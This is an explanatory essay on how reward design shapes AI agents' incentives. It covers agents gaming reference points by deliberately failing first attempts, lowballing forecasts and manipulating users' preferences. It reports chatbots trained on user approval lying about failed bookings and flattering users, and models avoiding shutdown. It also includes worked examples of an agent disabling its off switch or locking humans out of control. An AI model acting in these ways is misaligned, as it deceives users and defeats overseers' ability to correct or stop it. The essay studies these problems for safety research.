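| 0.25 | 1 | 40 | 20 | 20 |

The same condition applies to every cycle that returns the reference point to where it started, even if the agent doesn't wait for full adaptation, because each unit the reference point rises adds 1/$a$ in gains and each unit it falls adds λ/$b$ in losses.

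In the last row of the table, a user gets used to good service slowly but forgets it after a single bad day. An agent could provide good service for two days and then cause an outage on the third, earning 10 + 7.5 − 8.75 = 8.75 points every three days. Steady good service would be better for the user, but it would earn no more points once the user was used to it.

Discounting can remove the incentive to move the reference point, because an agent whose user is already used to good service has to take the loss before the gains. At a daily discount factor of 0.9, the agent still gains 7.7 points from one outage followed by steady service, but at 0.5 it loses 12.

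Loss aversion also gives less protection with prospect theory's exponent of 0.88. If the reference point adapts at once, a single loss of 10 counts as 7.6λ, while ten separate gains of 1 count as 10. At λ = 1.955, an agent that climbs in ten steps and falls in one still has a net loss, but if it climbs in 300 steps, its gains total 15.04 against a loss of 14.83. For any λ, a slow enough climb gives the cycle a net gain.

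A designer could respond by raising λ, but a high λ has drawbacks. *Incorporating Cognitive Biases into Reinforcement Learning for Financial Decision-Making* (2026) found that trading agents with a λ of 1.5 or 2 did not consistently do better than agents with equal weights, and that returns fell faster at 2.5 and 3. One possible reason is that an agent that weights losses too heavily stops trading.

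### Starting low

An agent can also profit from a single improvement if it controls the starting level. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a model to correct its own mistakes. The model answers a question twice, and each correct answer earns 1. The second attempt also earns a bonus of α times the improvement over the first, with α = 10. If training simply maximised the sum, the model should get the first answer wrong on purpose:

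| First attempt | Second attempt | Sum of rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 |
| Wrong | Right | 0 + 1 + 10 = 11 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 + 0 − 10 = −9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 |

Suppose the reward for the second attempt counts towards the first with weight γ, and the model can always get the second answer right. A right first answer then earns a total reward of 1 + γ, while a deliberate mistake earns γ(1 + α), which is larger whenever αγ exceeds 1.

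Kumar and colleagues set γ to 0, so training credits the first attempt only with its own result. In the first stage, a penalty also keeps first attempts close to those of the original model. On mathematics problems, first-attempt accuracy rose from 52.6% to 60.0% and second-attempt accuracy from 41.4% to 64.4%, so there was no sign that the model was deliberately failing first attempts. On a programming test, second-attempt accuracy rose from 56.7% to 64.6%, while first-attempt accuracy fell from 53.7% to 52.4%, a drop too small to be more than weak evidence of any effect.

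Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) also report this exploit in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*. They train a model to answer, argue against its answer, rule on the objection and answer again, and a model in their codebase learned to degrade its first answer so that it would have something to correct. Under their final reward, a deliberate mistake can at best break even, and the model may fail to recover from it. A right first answer that survives the objection earns 1, the right final answer earns another 1, and a correct ruling earns 0.4, for a total of 2.4. If the first answer and the objection are both wrong, a right final answer counts double, so the total with a correct ruling is again 2.4. First-answer accuracy rose from 53.3% to 55.6% on one base model and from 27.0% to 36.9% on another, about as much as with training for accuracy alone.

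An agent may neglect its first attempt even when late success earns only the same reward as early success. *Progress-SQL* (2026) describes agents that learn to write database queries with feedback between attempts. When the reward did not shrink with each extra turn, the agents took fewer turns at first but later went back to taking many, and they did badly when they had only one attempt.

*MusaCoder* (2026) instead bases much of the reward directly on the first attempt:

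$$\alpha\, s_1 + (1-\alpha)\,\max_k s_k$$

Here $s_k$ is the score of attempt $k$, and α now sets the weight on the first attempt's score. There is also a small bonus for early success. With α = 0.7, a program that scores 0.9 on its first attempt earns 0.9, and one that climbs from 0.2 to 0.9 earns 0.41. Because the formula never subtracts the first score, lowering that score can't help.

The risk is greater when the agent reports its own level of progress. In *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (2026), an agent estimates its progress at each step in hindsight and earns a reward for each increase. The sum of these rewards is proportional to the last estimate minus the first, which favours a low first estimate and a high last one. The method also rewards the agent for agreement between these estimates and the ones it made during the run, and for an opening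 estimate of 0. But all the estimates come from the agent, so agreement between them doesn't show that they are accurate. The reward for finishing the task depends on the environment and is harder to inflate.

### Lowering a person's expectations

Sometimes the reference point is in a user's mind. Loewenstein and Prelec cite an experiment in which some players' chances of winning a game rose over time and others' fell. Players were more satisfied when their chances rose, especially if they rose quickly, and less satisfied when their chances fell quickly than when they fell slowly. An agent judged by satisfaction ratings therefore has a reason to start with poor service and improve it.

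It can also leave the service alone and change the forecast. Suppose an agent frees 50 gigabytes, each worth 1 to the user, who compares the result with what the agent promised. In Kőszegi and Rabin's formula, with η = 1 and λ = 2, the user's rating is:

| Promised | Delivered | Gain or loss term | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50 | −20 | 30 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 40 | 50 | +10 | 60 |

Promising 10 gigabytes less raises the rating as much as honestly promising and freeing 10 more.

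Forecasting low works best on a user who had no prior expectations. If the user already expected 60 gigabytes, a forecast of 40 is bad news. If the rating covers the whole conversation and counts the bad news in full, the news lowers the rating by 40 and the pleasant surprise at the end raises it by 10, leaving a rating of 20. An honest forecast of 50 would have led to a rating of 30. Users may also learn that the agent always beats its forecasts, and come to expect 50 when it promises 40.

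In *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, Blain and Rutledge (2020) studied people's happiness during a learning task in which reward size and probability were unrelated. Momentary happiness depended on whether people won more or less often than they had learned to expect, not on the size of the rewards. An agent that maximised this kind of happiness could do more by making success seem unlikely than by making it more valuable. A short laboratory task is weak evidence of how people would rate an assistant after a year, but developers often collect ratings immediately after a task, when a surprise is still fresh.

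### Simulated agents with aspirations

A changing standard can also be useful. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, simulated agents that learned from

$$f = w_1\, r + w_2\,(r - Q) + w_3\,(r - \rho)$$

Here $r$ is the actual reward, $Q$ is the agent's current estimate of the long-run value of its action, and ρ is an aspiration level. The agents searched a 7-by-7 grid for food worth 1 point per step. They learned from $f$, but Dubey and colleagues judged them by the total of $r$ and looked for the weights and aspiration level that maximized this total.

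| What the agent learned from | Food in one place (2,500 steps) | Food moves every 1,250 steps (5,000 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual reward only | 1,322 | 840 |
| Reward compared with expectation | 1,447 | 1,483 |
| Reward compared with aspiration | 2,097 | 2,669 |
| Both comparisons | 2,067 | 2,846 |

Aspirations helped because they made the agents explore. With ρ = 0.95, an empty square gives −0.95, so the agent soon prefers squares it has not tried. The comparisons also helped agents move on when the food disappeared. In a simplified four-square version, an agent that learned only from the actual reward could come to value the food square at 100, and it needed many empty visits to lower that value. With both comparisons, the value settled at about 1, and the agent left quickly.

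The same standard could also do harm. On a larger grid, where the agent returned to the start after every meal, the aspiration-only agent came to value the start so negatively that it put off eating. One such agent took three steps to reach food one step away. Lowering the aspiration by 10% halfway through the agent's life raised its total from 132 to 145. In another task, with ten almost equally good options, comparisons didn't improve the agent's choices and only lowered $f$.

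An agent with an aspiration of ρ = −0.1 gets 0.1 for standing on an empty square and will probably never find the food. Agents with very low aspirations had a high total of $f$ and a low total of $r$. An agent that could choose ρ to maximise $f$ would therefore choose the lowest value available and stop looking for food.

The simulated agents had no such choice, because the designer set ρ. Their expectations changed as they learned, but they could not plan for this because the state recorded only their position on the grid. An agent that could predict its own expectations might learn to keep them low. The benefits may also be smaller for agents that already explore well. When the options stayed the same and were easy to tell apart, a standard exploration method without any aspiration level beat the best schedule of aspirations, 4,876 to 4,796.

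### Designs that resist

Four kinds of reference point leave an agent less to gain:

| Reference point | Going up and down | Starting low | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| A level fixed in advance | Never beats staying up | Doesn't pay | Goes out of date |
| A level that others set | Never beats staying up | Doesn't pay | Copies of the agent may be among the others |
| The previous level, with equal weights | Earns nothing | Pays if the agent chooses the start | Ignores everything between start and finish |
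| The best level so far | Pays only once | Pays if the agent chooses the start | No penalty for falling back |

A fixed level works only if the designer sets it before the agent can influence it. If the designer measures it during a trial week, the agent has a reason to do badly that week. Using a fixed level can also penalize the agent for changes that other people make, as with side-effect baselines that use the starting state. And if the agent loses points for every step below the level, it has a reason to end the run early if it can.

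A reference level set by others works like an external habit in economics, which a person's own choices barely affect. Many current training methods do something similar by comparing each attempt with the average of several attempts at the same task. All the attempts come from the same model, but the method does not reward one attempt for making the others worse. If agents could communicate and expected to be compared with one another, they might agree to hold back.

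Equal weights are enough to prevent cycling when the reference point is the previous level, as in the method of Ma and colleagues. The agent also can't choose a low starting point in that method, because the environment sets the starting state and the developers count only checks that fail at the start. If the reference point adapts gradually, equal weights prevent cycling only if the reference point falls no faster than it rises. Every cycle gives zero total reward exactly when $b = \lambda a$. The total reward is then the change in the reference point divided by $a$, so it depends only on where the reference point starts and ends.

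*RetroAgent* (2026) compares each attempt with the best earlier performance on the same task and gives an extra reward only when the attempt beats it. An agent can't earn this reward again by getting worse and then recovering, but the reward doesn't discourage it from getting worse either. *Tev* (2026), which rewards changes in a measure of progress, criticises some competing scores because they don't account for regression.

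Designers can choose when to measure a user's expectations, even though they can't stop those expectations from changing. If the user says what they expect before the agent sends its first message, and the score uses that answer throughout, the agent gains nothing by lowering its forecast later. Designers can also penalize inaccurate forecasts. In the 50-gigabyte example, deducting 2 points for each gigabyte of error lowers the score for promising 40 gigabytes from 60 to 40, while an honest forecast still earns 50.

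## Which of a person's changing preferences should judge the trajectory?

Recording a user's expectations before the work starts stops an agent from gaining by lowering them. But preferences also change, and the agent may help change them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget the rule and order fast food. The assistant could follow either her original instruction or her new one. If its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, it could also ease her health worries until she is happy eating badly.

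Carroll and colleagues add the person's preferences, written θ, to the usual model of an agent. The agent's action can change θ as well as the state of the world, and each possible θ has its own reward function $R_\theta$. (θ covers beliefs and moods too, because current methods for learning rewards from people can't separate them from lasting preferences.) The value of a trajectory is then

$$U = \sum_{t} R_{\theta^?}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

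and the designer has to decide whose preferences to put in place of $\theta^?$.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. One exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he stays one until the system stops. His two possible selves rate each step as follows:

| | System shows a conspiracy theory | System does nothing |
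|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is now | −100 | 10 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

Suppose the objective adds up Bob's approval at each moment. The first exposure lowers the total by 100 because the present Bob hates it, but the altered Bob approves of every later one.

| Steps | Do nothing throughout | Show conspiracy theories throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
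| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

At any horizon longer than two steps, the best policy turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keeps him that way. This is an influence incentive, meaning that every best policy makes the person's preferences develop differently from how they would have if the agent had done nothing.

If Bob objected more strongly, influencing him would only take longer to become worthwhile. Even if he rated the first exposure at −1,000, influencing him would yield a higher total rating from the thirteenth step onward. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that a preference change that can't be undone becomes worthwhile over a long enough horizon if average approval per step is higher after the change than it could ever be without it. Bob could try to prevent this by making his objection grow with the horizon, but his altered self could respond by raising his own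 ratings, and neither would have a reason to stop.

Concluding from the sum that Bob is better off requires the two Bobs' ratings to be on the same scale. If 100 points from the conspiracy theorist Bob equal only 10 from the present Bob, showing him conspiracy theories stays 110 points behind doing nothing at every horizon. The ratings alone don't determine how to convert one Bob's points into the other's.

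Another example has the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she rates a nudge at −100. Once energised, she rates nudges at 100 and being left alone at −100. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana but the other system to leave Bob alone. No formula that uses only these numbers can do both, so the designer needs another fact about the two cases.

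### Putting preferences into the state

State augmentation, here adding Bob's preferences to the state, does not settle which preferences should be used to judge the trajectory. Bob's preferences change during the first exposure. The augmented state records them both before and after the change, but the reward for that step could still be −100 or 100, depending on which preferences are used.

If the designer follows the usual convention and judges each step by Bob's preferences at the start of that step, the result is the sum of his momentary approval, with the incentive described above. Without a convention, the question remains open. Carroll and colleagues point out that the extra information lets the agent apply a decision about whose preferences count, but the designer has to make that decision first.

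### Eight possible judges

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing which of a person's preferences should judge a trajectory. They test them on several small examples, including one adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In that example, a character named Derek has the greatest ambition of becoming a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He won't pursue it on his own, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will hate it.

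| Objective | Whose preferences judge | What the agent does to Bob | What it does to Derek | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at each moment | Influences him | Leaves him alone | The agent gains by making people easier to please |
| Final | The person at the end, looking back | Influences him | Encourages him until the last step | Earlier selves have no say |
| Initial | The person at the start | Leaves him alone | Encourages him | Locks preferences in, or changes them anyway |
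| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the agent | Leaves him alone | Encourages him | Gives no credit for helping someone's preferences improve |
| Constrained real-time | The person at each moment, but the agent must not alter how preferences develop | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Often allows little except inaction |
| Myopic | The person now, for the next step only | Leaves him alone | Encourages him | Misses later harm and limits what the agent can do |
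| Privileged | One self chosen by the designer | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Someone has to know which self is right |
| ParetoUD | Every possible self, each with a veto | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Often allows only inaction |

Under the final objective, the agent treats Derek strangely, keeping him writing for as long as possible and then stopping so that he has his old ambition back when he judges his years as a poet. For Bob, this objective favours influence even at a horizon of one step, because the first exposure produces the Bob who judges it.

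Several of these objectives resemble current practice. A recommender system that learns from clicks is rewarded according to the user's preferences at the time of each click, which is close to the real-time objective. Chatbot developers often ask people to compare finished answers and train the model on their choices, which is closer to the final objective. A developer who learns a model of someone's preferences once, then trains an agent to satisfy that model over long conversations, uses something like the initial objective.

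### Judging by the preferences someone had at first

The initial objective looks safe because it counts only the person's first preferences, so an agent gains nothing by changing them later. But those first preferences then determine how every later period is judged, as with the agent that has the first day's goals. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer learns his preferences, the best policy under this objective is to keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he later loses interest in them by chance, the agent draws him back. Learning his preferences again every month may not help, because he will ask for more conspiracy theories each time.

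The agent can also change someone while serving their original wishes. Derek initially prefers a life as a poet, but that life would change his preferences. The agent therefore encourages him to write, even though the later Derek rates every step −10. Carroll and colleagues point out that this rating could be arbitrarily low without changing the agent's choice.

Both faults can occur in a version of Overcooked, a game in which a person and a robot cook together. The player comes to enjoy whichever task they do more often. Each dish needs three onions but only one plate, so a player who enjoys delivering onions can get more enjoyment per dish. A robot with the real-time objective may therefore block the plates until the player gives up and learns to like delivering onions. If the player at first cares only about plates, a robot with the initial objective may stop them from ever picking up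 an onion, even when picking one up would raise the team's score.

### When every possible self has a veto

ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, avoids choosing between selves. A policy π must be at least as good as doing nothing by the standards of every set of preferences the person could reach:

$$E_\pi\Big[\sum_t R_\theta\Big] \ge E_{\text{nothing}}\Big[\sum_t R_\theta\Big] \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

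From the policies that pass, the agent picks one for which no alternative among them would make one self better off without making another worse off. The agent may still influence people, but only in ways that all their possible selves would accept.

Bob's present self rates each exposure to a conspiracy theory 110 points lower than doing nothing, so he vetoes any policy that includes one. The conspiracy theorist he could become also has a veto. Suppose the system could teach Bob to check sources, which he would rate at 20 now and at −150 as a conspiracy theorist. The conspiracy theorist rates doing nothing at −100, so he blocks the lesson, even though he would never exist if the system behaved well. Each additional self the system could bring about adds another possible veto.

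Inaction always passes the test because it can't be worse than itself. It is the recommended policy in four of the five examples Carroll and colleagues work out, and the recommendation in the fifth is hardly reassuring. Charlie wants to drink two glasses of water a day but always drinks one fewer than intended, so the agent makes Charlie anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that inaction always satisfies ParetoUD. This is too strong, since the second requirement rules out inaction whenever another policy helps one self and harms none. But they are right that the criterion would often recommend doing nothing. Tutors and therapists are useful largely because they change people, and some possible version of a student would rather have been left alone. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no action meets the criterion,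 developers should ask whether to build the system at all.

### How far ahead the agent looks

Developers can also limit how many steps of future reward the agent counts. This affects influence in three ways, not all in the same direction.

If it takes twenty steps to change someone's politics, an agent that trains with a horizon of ten can't complete the change and learn that it increases reward. A short horizon can also remove the incentive to influence someone even when the agent has enough time. Bob's system could convert him in one step, but it has a reason to do so only if it counts rewards over at least three steps.

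The third effect favours long horizons, because a short one leaves out later harm. Clickbait gets a click today but disillusions readers, who then rate everything the system recommends lower. A system that counts only the next click will choose clickbait, while one that plans ahead under the real-time objective will avoid it until the last step, when it has no future clicks to lose. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. So a developer who shortens the horizon to protect Bob may expose other users to clickbait, and no horizon is safe for every kind of influence.

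### Ignoring effects that run through a person's opinions

A designer could instead keep the same horizon and remove the agent's incentive to change certain parts of the world. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes this for what it calls delicate state. A part of the world, such as a person's political opinions, is delicate if nobody can say what value it should have and an agent that tried to change it could easily do harm.

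They reason with a causal diagram, in which an arrow runs from each thing to whatever it affects. For a system that recommends articles, two routes lead from its choice to its reward:

- recommendation → how well the article suits the reader → clicks
- recommendation → the reader's opinions → clicks

The second route gives the system a reason to shape opinions, for example by making readers more predictable. A path-specific objective counts only the first. To score an action $a$, the designer calculates the reward it would earn if the delicate state $Z$ had developed as it would have under a default action $\bar a$:

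$$\text{score}(a) = E\big[\,U(a,\; Z_{\bar a})\,\big]$$

The calculation also has to ignore indirect effects, such as a change of opinion from reading a suitable article. In Bob's case, with doing nothing as the default, the system evaluates every exposure as if he had never been converted. Each exposure scores −100, so the system leaves him alone.

Farquhar and colleagues first tested the idea in a tiny environment where an agent's task is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1 because the ice cream has mostly melted by then. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river. The path-specific agent treats the person's position as the delicate state. It calculates every reward as if the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing them and takes the long way.

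The path-specific agent responds to where the person actually is. When Farquhar and colleagues made it act at random 10% of the time, it occasionally pushed the person into the water by accident and then took the short route, and its average reward was 1.43. With a penalty of 11 for pushing, the ordinary agent's behaviour would have scored −1 and this agent's 0.9. A designer could easily have written that penalty here, but the method is for cases like political opinions, where nobody knows what to penalise. The method also gives the agent no reason to help the person out of the water.

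The second test used a simulated recommender system with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in whatever the system showed them, and those who clicked returned more often. Path-specific scoring slowed the drift in users' interests without a meaningful loss of accuracy. It added less than 15% to training time and didn't stop the system from earning loyalty through good recommendations. But interests still drifted, since even random recommendations changed them somewhat, and accurate ones changed them faster by repeatedly showing users the same topics.

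The method therefore protects people only if their opinions are stable, meaning that an agent is unlikely to harm those opinions by accident. Derek's preferences don't meet this condition. Carroll and colleagues class the method with the natural-shifts objective, under which the agent encourages him to write and treats his later misery as irrelevant.

The designer also has to separate the delicate part of the world from the rest, which is partly a moral decision, and to know what causes what. They must also observe the delicate state at least in part, which is hard when that state is people's opinions. Beyond a single step, even unlimited experiments on real users can't reveal the path-specific effect without further assumptions, because nobody can observe what a reader would have clicked on if they had read the same article but held the opinions they would have had otherwise. A simulator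 can calculate this, but the result is only as accurate as its model of people.

In an article on the same causal diagrams, Ward, Everitt and colleagues compare this method with a penalty for changing people's preferences. An agent with the penalty tries to keep a user's preferences as they would have been without its influence, so it may discourage a new hobby. A path-specific agent has no reason to encourage or prevent the hobby. For the same reason, it does nothing about echo chambers, in which people see more and more of what they already like.

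### What language models learn from users' approval

Until recently, the evidence that AI systems would act on such incentives came mostly from theory and simulated recommender systems. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied a chatbot in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users.

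Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to tell users that it had booked their ticket, since they couldn't see the error and gave bad ratings when told about it. When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, the model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and more of them went ahead. It also encouraged users who wanted to return to drugs or violence, if those users would reward it.

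At first every simulated user rewarded this behaviour, which is unrealistic. Williams and colleagues then made most users of a therapy chatbot reward good advice. Even when only 2% of users were open to manipulation, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful plans, while advising everyone else properly.

Adding safety examples barely reduced the harm, even when they made up 75% of the training data, although it improved the model's results on standard safety tests. Removing conversations that another model judged harmful worked better in some settings. In the booking task, this stopped the lies, but the model began to talk users out of their trips, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

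All of this happened in conversations of one or two turns, so a short horizon did not prevent it. Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to ten turns and found no significant increase in harm, but they attribute this to unstable training.

Models are rarely told about real users' weaknesses. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the model has no description of what each user wants. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, another small model, to improve the mood of simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. Such users make up 24.6% of the standard set for this kind of training, and Zhang and colleagues varied their share from 0 to 50%.

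They then gave the model 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged half of the posters to be at fault. Before training, the model told 34% of that half that they weren't. This figure rose by 3 to 4 percentage points for every 10 percentage points in validation-seekers' share of the training mix, and hardly changed when the mix had none.

A poster who asks for the truth is asking to be judged by the standard of someone who wants to know, but the request made almost no difference. Endorsement of at-fault posters rose by 11 points when they asked for honesty and by 13 when they asked for nothing, and the small gap could be chance. The model could still distinguish posters who were at fault from those who were not as well as before, but it endorsed both groups more readily.

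When Zhang and colleagues let the model see each user's goal during training, their result was closer to Williams and colleagues'. The model endorsed at least 96% of posters who wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with the others. So a model flatters the users who reward flattery if it can identify them, and otherwise flatters everybody a little more.

Common tests of flattery and empathy missed the change. Zhang and colleagues also examined released models that developers had trained for empathy. Five of the six usable ones were more likely than the models they were built from to endorse at-fault posters who had asked for honesty. In the most extreme case, the rate rose from 30% to 64%. This is weaker evidence than the controlled experiment because those models also differ from their originals in other ways.

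Neither experiment followed a real person whose preferences changed. The simulated users mostly had fixed desires, and the models learned to exploit them. The advice about smoking comes closest to Bob's case, because the model changed what users did and then received their approval, but Williams and colleagues concede that this set-up was unrealistic. There is good evidence that training on momentary approval rewards flattery and deception, but much less evidence on whether current systems learn to reshape people over months.

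Developers have met the milder problem in practice. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving chatbots in commercial use, reports that models of users' thumbs-up ratings were unsuitable as a direct training reward. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, but not after a useful clarifying question. The developers used these ratings only as an extra score for ranking candidate answers.

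### Limits on how preferences may change

Personalisation alone doesn't solve the problem. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that an assistant that adapts to each user usually still has a fixed target, the preferences it infers now. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) suggests that training should give someone's later answers more weight if they changed their mind after thinking a question through, but average out the noise if their answers merely fluctuate. A developer would first have to find out why the answers changed.

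Kanwal and Tran make the most detailed recent proposal. They let the agent maximise its best estimate of a person's well-being, but only with policies that respect limits on the whole course of the person's preferences. One limit is on influence. The designer picks a baseline policy $\pi_0$, measures how far the person's expected preferences are from where they would be under the baseline, and caps the total:

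$$\sum_t d\big(E_\pi[\theta_t],\; E_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big) \le B$$

A second cap limits the gap at each moment. The agent also must not create lasting conflict between a person's impulses and their deeper values or make their factual beliefs less accurate, and it must leave them largely satisfied with the trajectory when they look back on it. When the agent is unsure what someone wants, it should keep their options open.

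These limits can distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, which the ratings alone could not. In retrospect, the converted Bob approves of what happened to him just as the energised Diana does. But conspiracy theories make Bob's beliefs less accurate, while a nudge to exercise doesn't mislead Diana. A cap on influence treats the two cases alike if the baseline is inaction, but if Diana's baseline is a human trainer who would also have nudged her, the AI trainer's nudge doesn't count towards the cap.

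Kanwal and Tran report no experiments, and they leave open how to measure preferences, how large the caps should be and which baseline to use. The cap on influence can also have the same fault that Ward and colleagues found in penalties. Once an agent has used most of the influence it is allowed, it has a reason to keep a user's preferences near the baseline, even if the user is developing a harmless new interest. The rule about beliefs is easier to apply, since a developer can check many factual claims without deciding which version of Bob is the real one. However, it would not have helped Derek, because he knew from the start that poetry might make him unhappy.

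## Does caring about the course of events make an agent easier to shut down?

People who change their minds about what an AI agent should do may also want to switch it off. Suppose a company gives an agent a year to convert old files to a new format and scores it only on the number of converted files at the end. The agent expects to convert 1,000. There is a 30% chance that the company will switch it off partway through, with only 600 converted. The agent could disable the off switch, but it would then have time to convert five fewer files.

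| | Expected number of converted files |
|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 0.7 × 1,000 + 0.3 × 600 = 880 |
| Disable the switch | 995 |

The agent disables its shutdown switch, although nobody gave it a goal of surviving. If a faster replacement would take over after a shutdown, the agent would have a reason to press the switch itself. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues looked for a utility function that avoids both faults. Their ideal agent shuts down when someone presses the switch, has no reason to prevent or cause the press, and passes this behaviour on to any new system it builds.

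In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved that, under six assumptions, an agent leaves the button alone only if it values being on and being off exactly equally. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that the theorem leaves out the request to shut down, which gives the agent information. Suppose the agent's score also falls by 100,000 if it causes a catastrophe. It should then stop as soon as the request raises its estimate of the chance of a catastrophe above about 0.4%. But this works only if the agent's objective counts the catastrophe. An agent that counts only files would carry on. *Consequentialism & corrigibility* points out that even an agent that wants whatever future its overseer would prefer might resist shutdown, because it could take the overseer's brain apart to find out what that future is.

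There is some evidence that real models resist shutdown. Thorstad describes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 models a list of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three of the models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 (all since superseded), avoided the shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. An instruction to comply cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When researchers at Google DeepMind also told three models that they could comply by continuing to ask for problems, the resistance disappeared. The models may have been trying only to finish the task, so the experiment provides little evidence about agents with distant goals.

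### "Remain in control" and "end up in control"

Byrnes proposes giving the agent a second concern, about what happens along the way. The agent judges how well each plan fits the idea "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips", a standard example of a pointless goal, and how well it fits the idea "the humans will remain in control". It then combines the two judgements, perhaps in a weighted average, and picks the plan with the highest combined score.

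The word "remain" matters, because an agent could satisfy "the humans will end up in control" by taking control now and giving it back much later. Suppose the agent scores three plans from 0 to 10 and gives both ideas equal weight:

| Plan | Paperclips | Humans remain in control | Average with "remain" | Humans end up in control | Average with "end up" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work as agreed | 6 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 8 |
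| Lock people out for ten years, then hand back control | 9 | 0 | 4.5 | 10 | 9.5 |
| Lock people out for good | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The agent works as agreed under the "remain" wording but locks people out for ten years under the "end up" wording. Even under the "remain" wording, it locks people out permanently if control counts for less than 2/7 of the total. If the paperclip score has no upper limit, a large enough factory outweighs any fixed weight on control. A designer could instead replace the penalty with a rule that rejects every plan scoring too low on control.

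Byrnes expects an AI system to learn what "in control" means much as people do, from books and videos. In unfamiliar situations, where the usual signs of control no longer occur together, the agent could give a plan a lower score or ask a person. Byrnes calls this a hard and open problem, and isn't sure that "the humans remain in control" is exactly the right idea to teach. The agent would have little reason to rewrite itself to stop caring about human control, since a plan to do that would score badly on it, but it might still do so by accident.

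Such an agent would also make fewer paperclips than one that cared only about paperclips. Byrnes accepts this loss but thinks it is modest, because people care about more than future results and have still invented rocket engines. The loss could be a serious problem if developers compete, since a less careful developer could deploy the more effective agent.

### Utilities over histories were not new

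Earlier research had already considered utilities over histories, as a commenter pointed out after the essay originally suggested that it had covered only future states. In *Corrigibility*, utility depends on an action, an observation and a second action, the complete history of its three-step scenario. Stuart Armstrong's "indifference" method also defines rewards on histories. It adds a correction to the agent's utility so that shutting down is always worth as much as continuing. In the file example, a shutdown would earn the agent 400 extra points, so it would gain nothing by disabling the switch, but it would also gain nothing by repairing a broken one.

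So defining utility over histories doesn't solve the problem by itself, because someone still has to find the right function. Another commenter told Byrnes to express "the humans remain in control" mathematically in a toy environment so that others could look for faults, but Byrnes has not done so.

A third critic doubted that any function of the course of events could express the idea of people being in control. Suppose a designer ranks "nobody presses the switch" first, "someone presses it and the agent stops" second, and "someone presses it and the agent carries on" last. The agent has a reason to talk people out of pressing the switch. If the designer ranks the first two equally, the agent gains nothing by talking people out of it, but it also has no reason to leave them free to decide. People are in control if the agent *would* stop when they wanted it to, and a run in which nobody presses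 the switch doesn't show whether that is true. Side effects raised the same problem, because a record of what happened couldn't show what would have happened otherwise. Byrnes replied that the idea an agent learns could involve causes and counterfactuals. That may be right, but it makes the function harder to write down.

### What Turner proved

According to one critic, Alexander Turner found that preferences over trajectories lead to even more power-seeking than preferences over states. Whether they do depends on what a trajectory includes.

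Turner used small grids of pixels, but a simpler case shows the reasoning. An agent first accepts or avoids shutdown. If it avoids shutdown, it displays either 0 or 1 on a screen at each of the next ten steps. If it accepts, the screen stays blank. Now assign utilities at random and count how often the best possibility lies on each side:

| Utility depends on | Possibilities after accepting | Possibilities after avoiding | Share of utility functions that favour avoiding |
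|---|---|---|---|
| The last screen | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Every screen (an observation history) | 1 | 1,024 | 1,024/1,025 |
| Every screen and every action (an action-observation history) | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1/2 |

In the last row, the agent formally keeps choosing 0 or 1 after shutdown, though its choices have no effect. Each sequence of choices counts as a different history, so shutdown no longer reduces the number of possible histories. Turner proved general versions of these results. For any utility function over observation histories, most ways of rearranging its values favour the action that keeps more histories available. This tendency disappears for utility functions over action-observation histories.

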